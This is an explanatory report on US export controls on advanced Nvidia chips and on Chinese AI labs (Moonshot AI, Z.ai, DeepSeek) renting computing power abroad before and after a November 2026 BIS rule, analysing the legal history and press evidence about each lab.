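# Chinese AI labs' use of rented Nvidia chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

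## Advanced chips, the three labs and US export controls up to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which the American company Nvidia designs. For four years, Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could often still use them remotely by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Several of China's leading AI developers did so, according to press reports. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power on a large scale. The plans of developers including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek may depend on this rule.

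### What the chips do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. The design also suits AI models, because a model is essentially a long series of multiplications and additions on big tables of numbers. Data-centre GPUs also have fast memory and fast connections to neighbouring chips, and a typical server holds eight GPUs.

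The numbers in those tables are the model's weights, or parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, describes this process in its regulation *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An untrained model produces meaningless outputs. Developers feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights until the results improve. For the most advanced models, BIS wrote, this takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

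Rough arithmetic shows why training a large model takes thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 35 H100s, and training needs several times that space for intermediate results. Finishing the training in a practical time takes far more chips. In 2025 BIS set one of its thresholds at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so a single chip would take about 8,000 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would take nine or ten months. The chips need fast links because each adjustment of the weights uses results from all of them, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle.

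Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A handful of servers can hold even a very large model, and one user's request does not depend on another's, so a company can spread inference over many smaller sites, though a popular service may still need many chips in total. The developer can be on another continent for both training and inference, because code and data go in over a network and training ends with a file of weights that the developer can copy anywhere.

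Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100 and the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Hopper's successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and the later B300. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, converts the threshold in the November 2026 rule into about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, so US regulators count one B200 as a little more than two H100s.

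### The three labs

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. It released its flagship, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Sparks $30B Valuation Race* (2026). K3 approached the performance of the best models from the American labs Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 27 July Moonshot released the model's weights for anyone to download and run, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The valuation in that headline is in Singapore dollars and was equal to 35 billion US dollars.

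Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, the smaller of two planned models, which accepts images as well as text. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes it as stronger at coding tasks. *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, puts GLM-5.4 at more than 700 billion parameters and judges it still short of the American leaders. The article reports that the flagship GLM-5.5, at over 3 trillion parameters, is expected in December.

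DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Its release list includes a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, the full V4-Pro in August, and a lighter model, V4.1-Flash, in September, with an update in October. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, citing foreign media, reports that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan so far in a second funding round led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

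In June 2026, Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $30 billion and DeepSeek one of $59 billion, while Zhipu was valued at $80 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*. Investors have priced all three as major companies, so a lack of money alone does not explain their shortage of chips.

### How an export licence works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out controlled goods and the destinations, recipients and uses for which a seller needs a licence. In its application, the seller states what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose. BIS and departments including State, Defense and Energy then assess the application under a published policy. That policy may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban.

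US export controls apply to Nvidia's advanced chips even though factories in Taiwan produce most of them. Under its "direct product" rule, BIS also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology or software, and it has written a version of the rule specifically for advanced computing.

Its authority also extends beyond the first sale. A *reexport* is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a Malaysian company lawfully buys a rack of servers, shipping them to Shanghai is a reexport, while handing them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur is an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence, even though no American company takes part.

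The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads the second term broadly. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it rejected a commenter's view that sending equipment out for repair should not count as a transfer. BIS said that a repair shop is a new end user with a new end use, and so is a company that merely stores the item for someone else. It made an exception for a technician who comes to the authorised user's premises, provided that the user keeps possession and control of the equipment. Physical custody mattered a great deal in this reasoning, and a customer who rents computing power over a network never has custody of the chips.

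Two lists determine who counts as a restricted recipient. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that China includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes. BIS's chip rules name Macau alongside the group. The Entity List contains specific organisations. When one of them is the buyer, consignee or end user in a transaction, the seller needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025.

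### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China or to certain organisations on the Entity List. Separate provisions covered the machines that make such chips. BIS gave military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons. For most buyers, the licence requirement depended on the destination, so an advanced GPU needed a licence to go to Shenzhen but generally not to Singapore.

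Nvidia worked around the 2022 limits by designing versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips. BIS pointed to credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were "accessing and operating" data centres outside China. It rewrote the controls in October 2023.

BIS simplified the technical limit by introducing a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest category began at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a high "performance density" (TPP relative to chip area). The lower threshold was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit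 by combining many smaller chips.

BIS also extended its licence requirements to cover D:5 and two further groups of countries that raise national-security or missile-proliferation concerns, except for some close US partners. It did this to see shipments that might be on their way to China. Applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval.

The headquarters test was the most important change for renting. A seller now needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knew that the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS said it aimed to stop such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models on them. The control therefore covered a Chinese-owned data centre in Frankfurt but not a German-owned one there, even if Chinese developers rented its machines.

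One commenter had warned BIS that Chinese users could move their computing work to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, through "infrastructure as a service", the industry's term for renting out computing power. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response. It then asked the industry what further rules might be warranted, how a provider would tell that a customer was developing a large model with dangerous potential uses, and whether providers should have to verify who their customers are. But the 2023 rule placed no general licence requirement on rental, and BIS did not adopt one until three years later.

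### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made a far more ambitious attempt in its last days. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and required compliance with most of it by 15 May. Sellers would have needed a licence or a licence exception to send advanced chips to any country.

Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally receive the chips without a licence after certifying that they met certain conditions. The existing near-ban continued for China and the other countries in group D:5. BIS planned to allocate every other country a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with additional room for data-centre companies that passed a security review. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models if those weights were not public, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training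 operations.

BIS described this as a strategy focused on the "physical locations" of model weights and large clusters of chips. But it also touched on remote use, which complicates the claim that every control before November 2026 ignored it. To use the exception, a company in a partner country had to certify that it would not rent customers based outside those countries enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. BIS also warned cloud providers that if they helped train such a model for a customer whose parent company was outside the partner countries, there was a substantial risk that the customer would illegally export the finished weights and that the provider would have aided the violation.

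Those provisions would have covered only the very largest training runs, and in the event they covered nothing. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from US allies, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it with something else. What that would be remained unsettled for a year and a half. The text of the old rule stayed in the regulations in the meantime, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were left unsure whether the parts of it that restated earlier BIS guidance still held. (A separate rule of January 2026 dealt with licensed sales of some chips to China itself.)

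The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule. In it, BIS also set out the control that already applied to Chinese companies abroad. This was still the 2023 headquarters test, which required a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A data-centre operator without such a parent, in a country that needed no licence, could buy the chips and choose its own customers. BIS has since made assertions about the legal status of some of those past arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable.

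## How renting computing power abroad differs from importing chips

Remote access means using a chip over a network while it stays in a data centre in another country. A Beijing developer with remote access to an H100 in Malaysia can train a model on it but never holds it, so cannot resell it, take it apart or ship it home. When the contract ends, the developer loses access to the chip but keeps the trained model, which was its reason for wanting the chip.

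Chinese companies also get Nvidia chips in other ways, and US law treats each differently. *Diversion* means moving chips to a place or user that the export licence or the law does not allow. Smuggling is the clearest example, as when an operator in Malaysia buys servers for its own data centres and then sends them to Shenzhen without a licence. This is still diversion even if the operator had been lawfully renting the same servers to a Shenzhen company.

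With a US license, a Chinese company can import the chips into China. The January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. That policy doesn't cover the stronger B200, so a Chinese company could rent a better chip abroad than BIS was likely to let it import.

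Renting is most easily confused with buying through a foreign subsidiary, because in both cases the chips stay abroad and engineers in Beijing use them remotely. But a company that rents from an independent operator receives no chips, while a subsidiary owns the ones it buys, and since November 2023 the headquarters test has required a licence for such sales.

### One rental from end to end

Suppose a developer in Beijing wants 2,000 B200s for three months to train a model, and finds them in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A property company owns the building and supplies electricity and cooling. A neocloud, a company that mainly buys AI chips and rents out their use, leases floor space and owns the 250 servers that hold the chips. Its technicians install the servers, replace failed parts and run the network between them. A large cloud company may do all of this itself, and a small one may hire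 contractors for most of it.

The developer's subsidiary in Singapore signs as the customer. The contract sets the number of chips, the period and the price. It would normally reserve particular servers for a job like this, since a big training run cannot easily share them. A reseller may also sign and pass the capacity on, in which case the neocloud may not know who is using its machines.

The neocloud then gives the developer's engineers login credentials, and they upload their training code and data from Beijing over an encrypted connection. Thirty trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), at about four bytes each, come to 120 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit line carries in a little over a day. The servers run the code for weeks and regularly save copies of the half-trained weights, so that a breakdown does not force the engineers to start over. The engineers then download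 the final weights. For a model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which takes about forty minutes on the same line. A developer that wants the machines for inference copies a finished model onto them instead. Users' requests then come in over the internet, and only the answers for users in China have to be sent back there.

Before November 2026, export law dealt directly with only one part of renting computing power abroad, the shipment of servers to the neocloud in Malaysia. BIS could ask where the servers were going and who would receive them. But when the neocloud then rented out their computing power to an ordinary customer, BIS had long regarded that as a service rather than an export.

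### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) took this view before the AI boom, in a January 2009 advisory opinion responding to an October 2008 inquiry about whether export controls applied to cloud computing. It wrote that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

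BIS also said it would not treat the provider as the exporter when a foreign user takes the results of a computation home, because the user gets the main benefit of that transfer. The opinion was about ordinary data, but its reasoning applies equally to model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have changed that, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed it.

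A provider that sent the customer unpublished manuals, technical help or controlled software was still exporting those things. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. If a computer had gone abroad under a licence that restricted who could use it, the restriction generally stayed with the machine even when the owner used it to provide an uncontrolled service. BIS waived one such restriction for cloud systems in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That condition fits modern training clusters poorly, because a customer may occupy the same identifiable servers for months.

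The opinion also applied only to the facts in the letter, and BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. The letter described a provider that could not see what its customers were running. A neocloud that builds a cluster to one customer's specification and helps tune its training runs differs considerably from that provider.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the same reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. The foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country, though BIS acknowledged that some technology might. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the explanation of how providers could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. But the 2009 and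 2014 opinions are both about the service, and much of the later argument arises because neither gives anyone permission to acquire the chips.

### The guidance of May 2025 and May 2026

In May 2025, as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which updated its earlier opinions with a list of activities that might need a licence. A seller might need one to supply chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train AI models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China. A provider that already had the chips might need one if it started using them for such training, and an American might need one to support the training in some other way.

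All of this applied only if the party knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or weapons of mass destruction. Training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company did not meet that condition. "Knowledge" in these regulations does include awareness of a high probability, and BIS reminded companies that they may not deliberately avoid finding out. It added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* described the statement as a warning especially to foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use. The statement was not a regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out, but it raised the level of checking that BIS expected. It covered training but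 not inference.

A year later BIS had to resolve a different question, about chip purchases. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations. According to Crowell & Moring, when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies were unsure whether BIS had also suspended the test. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, might have been free to buy those chips.

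On 31 May 2026, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stated that the license requirement had applied everywhere outside the United States since 17 November 2023 and still did. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covered the chips and any servers or other products containing them. Baker McKenzie (2026) connect the timing of the guidance with a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The office had found that BIS never completed the required notice to Congress of its non-enforcement policy. According to Liu (2026) in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Beijing criticised the guidance,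 while lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new curb.

By mid-2026, sending a chip to a Chinese company anywhere in the world required a licence, but renting computing power to the same company generally did not. BIS's guidance left the boundary between the two vague, because it referred in one place to exports "to" companies headquartered in China and in another to chips "for" them. A rented chip is not sent to the tenant, but one could argue that it is "for" the tenant.

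BIS also gave "bona fide" data-centre operators a reprieve "until further notice". If they otherwise followed the regulations, the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, took this to cover data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) observed that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. The reprieve did not clear anyone to buy more chips, and Baker McKenzie advised operators taking on new customers or adding capacity to still check their obligations under the May 2025 statement.

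### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to control the access itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Republican congressman Mike Lawler introduced in April 2025, would amend the 2018 statute behind BIS's regulations to add remote access to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that the government can regulate. The bill's text, printed with the House debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item "through a network connection" from somewhere other than the item's location. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Even negligent access counts, though the bill does not lower the standard of intent for a criminal conviction.

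The bill would have given the Commerce Department the power to end rentals, but would not have ended any by itself. One of its cosponsors, the Republican Michael Baumgartner, gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Another Republican, Bill Huizenga, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The Democrat Gabe Amo also supported the bill, and criticised the Trump administration for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement.

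The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. That committee already had a companion bill, which Republican senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, and wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists no later action on it.

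BIS issued its rule in November without the new statute. It could do so because the rule applies to the chips themselves. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a large volume of computing power. A later change of use can also require a licence, even if no chip moves. The rule does not cover access itself. Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, judges that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

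### Hard cases

Suppose that a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from an independent local operator. Before 19 November 2026, the subsidiary's parentage did not matter unless someone involved knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, because the operator received the chips and the subsidiary received only a service. On the 2009 reasoning, even an organisation on the Entity List could arguably rent, because the list restricts the supply of controlled items, which do not include computing services. A provider with Zhipu as a customer would still have had more to explain than most if BIS had asked what it knew. Under the new rule, the subsidiary's parentage is decisive, and 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold.

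If the same subsidiary bought the 1,000 chips instead, the seller would need a licence, as has been the case since November 2023, even though the subsidiary is in Singapore. Paying the local operator to house and run the machines would not change this, because the subsidiary would still be acquiring them. The engineers in Beijing would notice no difference from renting. A seller who went ahead without a licence between May 2025 and May 2026, believing that BIS had suspended the requirement, deserves some sympathy but has no legal support in BIS's guidance.

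Renting is hard to distinguish from importing when an operator buys chips solely to fill one Chinese customer's order. The customer might choose the hardware, pay a large part of the price in advance and reserve the whole cluster for four years, which may be most of its useful life. The operator would formally own everything and sell a service, but the customer would in effect have paid for a data centre that it could not lawfully have bought.

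In the operator's favour, it keeps custody of the chips (the point that mattered in BIS's view of repair shops), can shut the customer out for breach of contract, and will have machines to rent to somebody else afterwards. Against it, the chips would not have left the factory without the Chinese order, which is arguably a natural meaning of chips "for" a Chinese company. The deal would look much more like a purchase if the customer had a right to take over the servers at the end of the contract, or if its staff had keys to the hall. BIS's guidance before November 2026 did not say where the line fell. The new rule makes the question less important for large clusters, which need a licence either way, but the question remains for a small cluster built to order, which is below the threshold.

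### Was the earlier renting lawful?

The answer affects companies that did this kind of business between 2023 and 2026. The dispute over the assertions that Morrison Foerster call contestable depends largely on a short passage in the background section of the November 2026 rule. In that passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "at present" a licence is required to supply advanced chips "for" entities with headquarters in China, and it called the new control a "logical extension of existing controls".

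The passage can be read narrowly, as restating the headquarters test and implying nothing about tenants. A broader reading is that chips an operator bought to serve a Chinese tenant already counted as chips for that tenant, so their supplier had needed a licence since November 2023.

The broad reading has some support. A cluster built to order gives a Chinese company what the headquarters test was meant to prevent, under another owner's name. An in-country transfer can happen while the chips stay in their racks, and if the tenant is the end user, then a new Chinese tenant could amount to one. The reprieve of May 2026 also makes more sense if BIS suspected that some operators held chips that had needed a licence and never got one. (It may simply have been thinking of chips sold outright to Chinese subsidiaries during the year of confusion.)

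Other evidence suggests that US export controls did not cover remote access before the November rule. Wiley Rein states that they did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS asked for ideas on regulating rental in 2023, which would have been odd if the rule it was issuing already covered the practice. In May 2025 it tied its warning about training for Chinese companies to weapons and military intelligence. That condition would have been largely unnecessary if all supply of chips for such training already needed a licence. The November rule also refers to "new restrictions" and sets a threshold below which the new control does not apply. In the House debate, supporters from both parties assumed that existing law did not reach remote access, but sponsors of a bill have an incentive to describe a gap, and Latham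 & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls the loophole "perceived".

The narrow reading is much stronger for ordinary renting, where an independent operator bought the chips for its general business. BIS had told the public since 2009 that its regulations did not cover such a service, and it would have trouble punishing companies for believing it. Clusters built to order for a single Chinese customer carry greater legal risk, because the operator's purchase is hard to separate from the customer's need. Neither reading protects smuggled chips or chips bought under a false description of the buyer.

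The legal risk lies mainly with whoever sold, shipped or transferred the chips, since they have the duty to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to preventing existing restrictions from being "circumvented", which can mean lawful avoidance as well as a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, after which they "face future export restrictions". This threatens their future supply but does not declare past rentals illegal. However, the May 2026 guidance had also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* suggested that BIS may expect exporters to review old transactions. BIS is taking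 comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise affected companies to consider submitting their concerns.

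## What Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are reported to have rented

News reports about the November 2026 restrictions often group Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek together. For example, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) names all three as labs whose progress could slow. But the evidence about each lab differs greatly. Officials and unnamed sources have linked Moonshot to specific chips in specific countries. Z.ai has published its spending on computing services, but the figures don't establish where the machines are. DeepSeek has described its own chips in unusual detail, and little evidence connects it with overseas rental.

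### Three senses of dependence

A lab can "depend" on rented overseas capacity in three senses: it rents much of its computing power abroad (share), nothing else could do the same work (necessity), or a substitute would take a long time to arrange (replacement time).

The share of a lab's computing power that is abroad depends on whether it is measured by chips, processing performance or spending. A lab with 1,000 B200s in Malaysia and 1,000 H100s in Beijing has half its chips abroad, but about 70 per cent of its processing performance. Spending would give another figure, because prices differ between countries.

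A lab can depend heavily on chips rented abroad even if they supply a small share of its computing power. Suppose a lab rents a tenth of its computing power abroad, but that tenth is its only cluster with enough fast, closely linked chips to train a flagship model. The rest is scattered over many small sites, which can answer users' requests but cannot take over the training. Conversely, a lab that rents most of its capacity abroad for inference depends on it less if it could run the same models on Chinese chips at home.

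A lab can usually replace lost inference capacity quickly, since it can copy a finished model to another provider's servers in hours if that provider has servers free. Training is harder to move because the lab may have to wait for a large cluster. If the new chips come from a different manufacturer, its engineers must also rewrite parts of the training code and check that long runs stay stable. A leading model can look old after six months, so such a delay is serious even if the lab eventually recovers all its capacity.

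Outsiders have little information about what any of the three rented. Before 19 November 2026, BIS had no licence applications for rentals to examine. In August 2026, its enforcement arm was still working out where Chinese companies rented. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, citing Bloomberg, describes two lists the agency was compiling, one of countries with black markets in smuggled chips and the other of countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely.

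Press reports often omit the customer's name, even when they are fairly specific. On 12 November, Reuters cited three unnamed people who described a rush to reserve overseas capacity before Washington tightened the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises their account, in which a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. Those smaller labs might include Moonshot AI, Z.ai or DeepSeek, but the account is not evidence about any of them.

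### Moonshot AI

According to press reports, Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. More specific claims concern Thailand, Europe, Indonesia and a city in western China.

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of breaking US export controls. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post. A GB300 combines two B300 GPUs with a general-purpose Nvidia processor and belongs to the Blackwell generation, which US rules keep from Chinese buyers.

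The post treats both "acquired" and "accessed" as violations, but the two words have different legal consequences. Acquiring chips would come under the headquarters test, while "accessed" may describe only ordinary renting. Kratsios may have known of something that made the Thai arrangement unlawful, such as a sham owner or servers bought under a false description, but the published accusation includes no such detail. US officials had already been examining whether firms were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, which would fit "acquired" better than "accessed".

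The reported accusation also doesn't give the number of chips, the operator's name or a starting date, and Kratsios said only that the chips were "likely" used for training, which means he inferred it. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews, although Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's head disagreed with Kratsios. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios offered no evidence for a separate allegation in the same post that K3 incorporated outputs from an Anthropic model. As a senior official with access to intelligence, Kratsios may well be right about Thailand, but the public has only his word for it, and the government was arguing for tighter controls at the time.

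The claim about western China rests on documents, but it does not concern overseas capacity. Bloomberg obtained financing papers that describe an August 2026 deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 B300 servers in Qingyang (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers' owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the papers do not show where that company got them. To pay for the servers, Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

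Moonshot disputes the papers, denying any business relationship with the owner and saying it neither took part in nor approved the financing. Lingmeixin had a reason to name a famous tenant to its bank, because expected rent makes a loan look safer. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, which could mean that someone corrected a mistake or hid a true statement. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, say they do no business with the firms involved.

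Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US licence for these chips. If no one did, someone diverted them into China, and renting them out later would not make that lawful. At eight chips per server, the deal covers 256 B300s, which is too few to be Moonshot's main training cluster.

The price, if genuine, helps to explain a preference for renting abroad. Under the contract, Moonshot would have paid 432 million yuan, or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimates is four and a half times the going rate in the United States. An overseas provider charging close to the American price would be far cheaper, and before November 2026 the customer would also have run less legal risk.

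*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that Moonshot was also looking for capacity in Europe by early November. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. Neither report describes a signed contract.

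Blackwell chips are well suited to serving a model as large as K3. A model that would fill 35 H100s needs only ten B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so less data passes between chips for every answer. Blackwell chips are more a convenience than a necessity, since older chips can run the same model at a higher cost, and Moonshot has published K3's weights, so other companies can offer the model from their own servers.

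The best-described overseas contract is one that Moonshot cancelled. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, citing unnamed people, reports that the company dropped an agreement for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after the new US rule. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *中기업, 엔비디아 칩 수급난… AI 반도체 공급망 구축 박차*, adds that the other party was an Indonesian cloud provider, that the chips were B300s and that the rental was to start in 2027 at the earliest. Because the rental had not begun, the contract is evidence of where Moonshot planned to expand, and cancelling it did not take away any chips already in use.

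*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an index that put the price of renting a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October. At that rate, the contract's $150 million would buy about 19 million chip-hours, enough for about 2,200 chips for one year or 740 for three. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, so the actual number of chips may be higher.

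A B300 is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so the one-year version of the contract would provide the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. A cluster that size would take around 19 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about two months for a run a tenth as large. The Indonesian capacity could therefore have trained a substantial model or served a great many users. No report specifies which Moonshot intended.

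People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas capacity. The Business Times carried the report on 26 November. It is the only report that directly addresses how much Moonshot depends on that capacity. The sources are unnamed and describe an internal expectation, but their account is more useful for measuring dependence than a list of data centres would be, because it concerns what happens without them.

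If computing power alone set the pace of Moonshot's releases, losing a share *s* of it would multiply the interval between releases by 1/(1 − *s*), so the expected doubling implies a loss of roughly half. The share would be larger if some of the six months goes on work that more chips cannot speed up, or if Moonshot expected to replace part of what it lost.

The real share may also be below half. Moonshot may have been counting capacity that it planned to add abroad, such as the Indonesian chips. Its overseas machines may also be better suited to training than its machines in China, so that losing them would do more damage than their share suggests. Whatever the share, a lab that could move its training to other chips within weeks would have no reason to expect a delay of six months or more.

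### Z.ai

Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, published in December 2025, reports 2.2 billion yuan of research and development spending in 2024, including about 1.55 billion on computing services. In the first half of 2025, the company spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.15 billion on computing services. Computing services therefore made up about 70 per cent of the total in both periods. Because false statements in a prospectus have legal consequences, these figures are the firmest evidence of any of the three labs' spending on rented computing power.

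Z.ai spent 1.15 billion yuan (about $160 million) on computing services for research within half a year, about as much as Moonshot's whole Indonesian contract was worth. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical price in 2025, that would have paid for about 18,000 chips running continuously for six months. The true number could be much higher or lower, since Z.ai may have rented other chips at other prices and the fees may include storage and networking.

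But these payments are evidence only of renting in general. The total does not separate servers in China from servers abroad, or Nvidia chips from Chinese ones, so the 70 per cent does not measure Z.ai's dependence on overseas capacity.

Only one unnamed person in the Reuters article connects Z.ai with the new restriction. According to this person, Z.ai had hoped to finish training its flagship GLM-5.5 and release it before the end of the year, but because of the new US limits the launch might slip to early 2027 or beyond. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The same article attributes part of the existing delay to American labs' improved defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

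The person's remark most naturally suggests that Z.ai was using overseas chips to train GLM-5.5, or was about to. But the rule could also delay a lab that rented nothing abroad, if many Chinese companies looked for replacement capacity at home and this raised prices and lengthened waiting lists there. The remark supports the first reading somewhat better because it refers to a particular model near the end of its training. It does not specify a country, provider or number of chips.

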